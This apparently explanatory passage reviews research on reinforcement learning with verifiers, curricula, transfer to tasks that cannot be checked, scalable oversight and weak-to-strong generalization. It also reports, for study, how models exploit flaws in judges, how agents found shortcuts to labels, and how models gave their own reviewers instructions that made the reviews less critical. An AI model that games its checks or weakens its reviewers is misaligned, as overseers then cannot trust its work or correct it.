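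The formula also shows why it is hard to start reinforcement learning on long problems. At 50% per block, a solver needs about 1,000 attempts on average for each success, and in most groups of attempts every reward is zero. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) proves that training can avoid needing so many attempts under certain conditions.

Their theory covers tasks in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a state. The largest-sum task fits this form if the state is a pair of numbers: the largest sum of a run ending at the current position and the largest sum of any run so far. After the first two numbers of [2, −5, 4, 1], the state is (−3, 2). This state and the remaining two numbers are enough to compute the final state, (5, 5).

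A long problem can be split into short blocks, with a verifier checking the state at the end of each one. If the solver gets a block right half of the time, it needs two attempts on average before the verifier accepts the state. It can then start the next block from that correct state. Ten blocks take about 20 short attempts, compared with about 1,000 attempts at the whole problem.

The algorithm, AutoLearn.RL, trains on the accepted blocks to produce a model of short blocks that is accurate enough to chain together. It uses boosting, which trains several models in turn, each concentrating on cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote. If the combined model is wrong on at most 2.5% of blocks, it can be wrong on at most 25% of ten-block problems, because the error rates add up to at most 10 × 2.5%. Once full-length successes are common, training can continue on the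 long problems themselves. The number of checks needed to reach that point grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, whereas the work needed to train directly on long problems grows exponentially.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The current state contains everything needed for the next step.
- The same rule applies at every step, with no randomness.
- The solver already has a reasonable chance of getting any short block right.
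- A verifier can check the state at any point, as well as the final answer.

Many reasoning tasks do not meet the first condition. For example, a step in a mathematical proof may use any earlier result, so the relevant state can grow to include the whole proof. The last condition matters most when references are scarce. For the largest-sum task, a reference program could check a state halfway through by running on the first half of the list. Without a reference program, the trainer has no reliable way to decide which blocks to accept. The theory greatly reduces what the solver must be able to do at the start but still requires trusted checks at every length.

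### Does the order of training tasks matter?

Many developers use a curriculum, which presents easy tasks first and harder ones later. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced E2H Reasoner, which divides tasks into four levels and gradually changes the probability of choosing each level. It shifts away from the easiest tasks early because a solver that practices them for too long may learn shortcuts that fail on later tasks.

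The table compares E2H Reasoner with GRPO training on a random mixture of the same four levels. It shows the percentage of tasks solved at the hardest trained level and at a harder level not used in training. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

| Task and level | Qwen2.5 1.5B, random order | Qwen2.5 1.5B, E2H | Llama 3.2 3B, random order | Llama 3.2 3B, E2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
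| Blocksworld, hard | 21.1 | 32.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Blocksworld, not trained | 2.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Countdown, hard | 18.1 | 41.0 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| Countdown, not trained | 9.2 | 19.2 | 2.7 | 24.3 |
| MATH, hard | 46.3 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| MATH, not trained | 25.7 | 27.6 | 10.2 | 14.5 |

Most of the differences favor the curriculum, but the comparison is tilted toward it because Parashar and colleagues tried three versions of the schedule and reported the best one for each task. On hard Countdown puzzles, the best version gave Qwen 41.0%, while the other two gave 18.9% and 17.1%, about the same as random order. On hard MATH problems, random order left Llama below its untrained score of 24.1%, so part of the gap between the curriculum and random order comes from random-order training making the model worse.

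The experiments support including easy tasks more strongly than they support ordering tasks by difficulty. Qwen solved none of the hard Blocksworld puzzles after training on the medium and hard ones, with or without the easy ones. Adding a fourth, trivial level raised its score to 21.1%, even when the puzzles came in random order. The trivial puzzles presumably provided the first rewards.

Mordig and colleagues found no reliable benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of training updates for each. On arithmetic chains with 11 to 18 steps, the random and easy-to-hard versions of four models differed by at most 2 percentage points. Results were similar for logic puzzles and another type of arithmetic problem. Reinforcement learning usually improved accuracy on the harder problems,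 while imitating worked solutions sometimes reduced it. Kordi and colleagues saw weak transfer after fine-tuning, but these results suggest that reinforcement learning may do better.

Differences in starting ability may partly explain the conflicting findings on curricula. Before training, Qwen solved only 0.1% of the hard Countdown puzzles, so a group of eight attempts had less than a 1% chance of containing a success, and early training on these puzzles was mostly wasted. Llama 3.2 1B solved between 39% and 95% of the arithmetic chains at each level used for training, so every level provided rewards from the start. But ordering does not always help when the starting score is low. In the other arithmetic task, the same model began with only 4% on the hardest trained level and reached 94% with either order.

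The content of the easier tasks can matter more than their difficulty. In one Manufactoria experiment, the solver first learned basic puzzles, then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then moved on to puzzles about finding a color sequence. It solved nearly all of these final puzzles when the intermediate family also involved matching patterns, but its success rate stayed low when the intermediate family treated colors as binary digits and compared numbers.

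### Checked answers at the harder levels

These curricula reduce training time more than they reduce the need for references. E2H Reasoner rewards correct answers at all four of its training levels, so it needs references for hard tasks too. Only its scores on the level left out of training show how it performs beyond those levels. The partial-credit method for Manufactoria needs trusted tests for the difficult puzzles, and AutoLearn.RL needs a verifier that works at every length.

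The main experiments in *OMEGA*, the ball simulations, Countdown and the arithmetic chains are closer to a real shortage because the solver received rewards only at the easier levels. Researchers still used correct answers to the harder tasks to measure the results. Without those answers, a developer could not tell whether training had improved the solver on harder tasks, as it did for many logic puzzles, or made it worse, as it did for some matrix problems.

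Zhang and colleagues recommend training on tasks that the solver fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. Finding these tasks requires a reliable way to recognize the rare success. As the solver improves, the most useful tasks become harder, and the developer needs correct answers for those too.

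## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that cannot be checked?

A task can be hard to solve, hard to check, or both. Finding the largest sum in a list of a million numbers is harder than in a list of ten, but the same reference program can check both answers. Deciding which of two correct programs will be easier to maintain in five years may take only a minute, but no test can confirm the answer today.

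The experiments on harder problems all measured success against known answers, so they show that a skill can carry over to harder tasks but leave open whether it carries over to tasks for which nobody has the answers.

### From mathematics to conversation

Most requests in ordinary conversation have no answer key, so they can be used to look for this second kind of transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on 5,000 prompts each. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects, chat requests, or an even mix of chat requests and one of the other two types. The reward came from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a reference.

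The table shows the results in percent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, picks the tested model's response over one by an older version of GPT-4.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
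| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Web questions with verifier, chat with reward model | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics and chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
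| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9% and the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%. Much of this gain may come from learning to finish a response. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics. The AlpacaEval score had already reached 27.2% after five passes through the mathematics problems and was only 29.9% after fifteen, which also suggests a one-time fix. With chat prompts and the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 42.4% to 61.2% over the same period.

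Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained much less from training on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised these scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to checkable tasks, was stronger. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the Qwen model trained on the full set of chat prompts nearly matched the one trained on mathematics on both MATH-500 and HumanEval. On harder competition problems from AIME, it scored 11.7%, up from 7.7% before training but below the 14.3% scored by the model trained on mathematics.

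Better formatting does not explain the gain on MATH-500, because only 1.8% of the untrained model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat. However, Yin and colleagues counted responses that broke down into repetition as reasoning errors, so learning to finish its responses may have helped the model here too. Qwen models have also improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so the gain may come more from skills the model already had than from what it learned from chat.

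### What a chat score measures

A judge on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard decides which of two responses is better, without an answer key. Many of the requests have no single right answer. One training prompt, for example, asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A judge could prefer a clear, friendly list of hotels even if some of them had closed.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval score after mathematics training fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the score after chat training fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The chat-trained model scored higher with both judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain. Yin and colleagues did not rescore the untrained model with Gemini, so the gain from mathematics training under that judge is unknown.

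Longer responses and heavier formatting explain little of the chat-trained model's lead. Adjusting for both lowered its Arena-Hard score from 79.4% to 77.0% and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2% to 62.8%. But the adjustment doesn't account for other features that can make a wrong response persuasive, such as a confident tone. The evaluation may also have favored the chat-trained model, because it was trained to produce responses that a model of human preferences scores highly, and the judge may have been another model with similar preferences.

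Chat scores therefore show that people or models would probably like the responses. They are weak evidence that the responses are correct, and even weaker when the judge could not answer the question itself.

### Answers that a program cannot easily match

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check because they can take many forms. For example, a program may reject a correct list of solutions because its order differs from the reference answer's.

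On 750 answers to such problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones, a J of 0.68. A reward model trained for mathematics accepted 84.2% of right answers and 33.5% of wrong ones at its best threshold, a J of 0.51.

HERO combines the rule with the reward model. The rule puts each attempt's reward near 0 or near 1, and the reward model makes small adjustments within each group. Suppose the rule rejects all four attempts at a problem. If each received a reward of 0, the solver would learn nothing from them. HERO might give them 0.05, −0.01, −0.03 and −0.05. Under the GRPO formula, the advantages are then +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so the reward model alone determines what the solver learns. This helps if the top-ranked attempt is a correct answer in an unusual format.

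Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either 2,000 easy-to-verify problems, 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. Each cell in the table gives the average score on four easy-to-verify test sets, followed by the average on two hard-to-verify ones. After preliminary fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Rule-based verifier | Reward model | HERO |
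|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

With HERO, training on easy-to-verify problems gave the best results even on the hard-to-verify tests, beating training on hard-to-verify problems by almost 10 points. With the rule alone, training on hard-to-verify problems left the model slightly below its starting score on the easy-to-verify tests. This suggests that training on different problems can work better than training on the problems of interest if their answers can be checked more reliably.

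The advantage of easy-to-verify training was less consistent for a second model, OctoThinker-8B. With the rule alone, it scored 30.3 on the hard-to-verify tests after easy-to-verify training and 27.8 after hard-to-verify training. With HERO, it scored 32.6 after easy-to-verify training and 34.6 after hard-to-verify training.

All the "hard-to-verify" problems had reference answers, and a language model scored the solver's answers by comparing them with these references. The experiment therefore shows transfer to problems whose answers are hard to match against a reference, which is useful when a rule-based checker is too strict. It did not test problems with no known answer.

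### When approval does not show correctness

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates tasks with clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can usually recognize good writing even if they cannot define it. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is wrong in systematic ways.

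Their main example is research into whether a new AI system is safe. Developers cannot release the system into dangerous situations to see whether it causes harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Someone must then judge how well that evidence predicts the system's behavior elsewhere.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval does not solve the problem. If reviewers miss a certain kind of error, work that contains it earns as much reward as correct work, and the errors that remain after training will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. A solver learns to exploit systematic errors in a test or a judge in the same way, but here nobody has a better oracle to detect the exploitation.

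Combining many pieces of evidence can also produce false confidence. Ten studies that rest on the same false assumption can all be wrong, like programs that share a bug. Studies written by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

One approach to tasks that cannot be checked is to train on related tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on generalization. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also becomes better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers can measure the accuracy of its predictions but not the quality of its experimental designs. If they could reliably judge the designs, they could train on them directly. Confirming the transfer therefore requires either a theory that predicts when skills generalize or a better way to evaluate the real task.

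The other approach, scalable oversight, tries to provide that better evaluation by helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In a debate, for example, two models argue about an answer until a person only has to decide one small point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the small points are easier to judge than the original question, but some may still need expert judgment. Existing methods also have no good way to combine conclusions whose errors are related.

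### Failures that nobody would notice

Some evidence suggests that transfer can fail without any visible sign. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting a language model to judge whether statements are true. One method trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on simple comparisons between numbers and then applied it to harder tasks. Other methods used no labels.

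The methods often detected a more prominent feature instead of truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy at identifying the correct solution fell by more than 10 points. On political statements, nearly all the methods' predictions matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Their confidence was also about as high on political value judgments as on mathematics.

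A developer without correct labels would see only confident verdicts. Transfer did sometimes work. The probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

These results come from prompts and probes, so they may not apply to verifiers trained by reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with a method that uses no human labels matching or exceeding human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general assistant. But Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too favorable because they rarely contain a feature more prominent than truth and tend to have balanced labels and answerable questions.

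### The case for expecting transfer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks training on checkable tasks already generalizes well beyond them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with him, mostly agrees but predicts weaker performance on tasks unlike those in training. It adds that more work is checkable than people tend to assume, because many large tasks have parts that can be checked separately.

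This reply is strong when the unchecked part of a task is small. Someone designing an experiment can test the code, check the statistics and repeat the measurements, which leaves fewer decisions to judgment. Many of the remaining decisions may have little effect on the conclusion. People can also keep reviewing the most important results for some time and correct errors they see repeatedly.

Bowkis and colleagues answer that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing is poor evidence of transfer, because people can judge writing and developers train models on those judgments. Support for Amodei's view would have to come from improvement on tasks that trainers could not judge. Review helps only with errors that somebody eventually notices. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes work on hard-to-check tasks that turned out much worse than it had first seemed. Having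 a separate copy of the model review the work helped in straightforward cases, but models that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on tasks whose answers exist but are hidden from the people supervising the training. Non-experts could supervise work that only experts can judge, and the experts could then grade the results. Models could also attempt research questions that scientists answered after the models' training data ended. Good results would make transfer more plausible, though developers would still have to assume that it extends to tasks with no available experts.

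### Weak teachers and strong students

In an early experiment of this kind, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes, and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. As Hase and colleagues did for easy data, they measured the share of a gap recovered, in this case the gap between the small model's score and the score of the copy trained on correct labels. The stronger model can outperform the small one because it may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

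With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were poor when predicting which chat responses people prefer, the task closest to training a reward model. Burns and colleagues also warned that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, but nobody has written examples of work beyond human ability. A future model may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

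*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) reported much better results on chat preferences with smaller models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent a total of 800 hours searching for better methods and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

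Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution would let researchers train models on tasks whose outcomes cannot be graded, but the search for one depended on grading. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the true labels, so they knew which ideas worked. They also found shortcuts, such as using the most common answer to a mathematics problem as the label, or identifying which model had written a program and how often that model was right.

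One of the agents' top methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, gave no clear benefit at a larger scale. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The method used the untrained model's preferences to correct the weak labels, but on the production data those preferences were too slight to help. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they prompted it only for a one-token choice between two responses.
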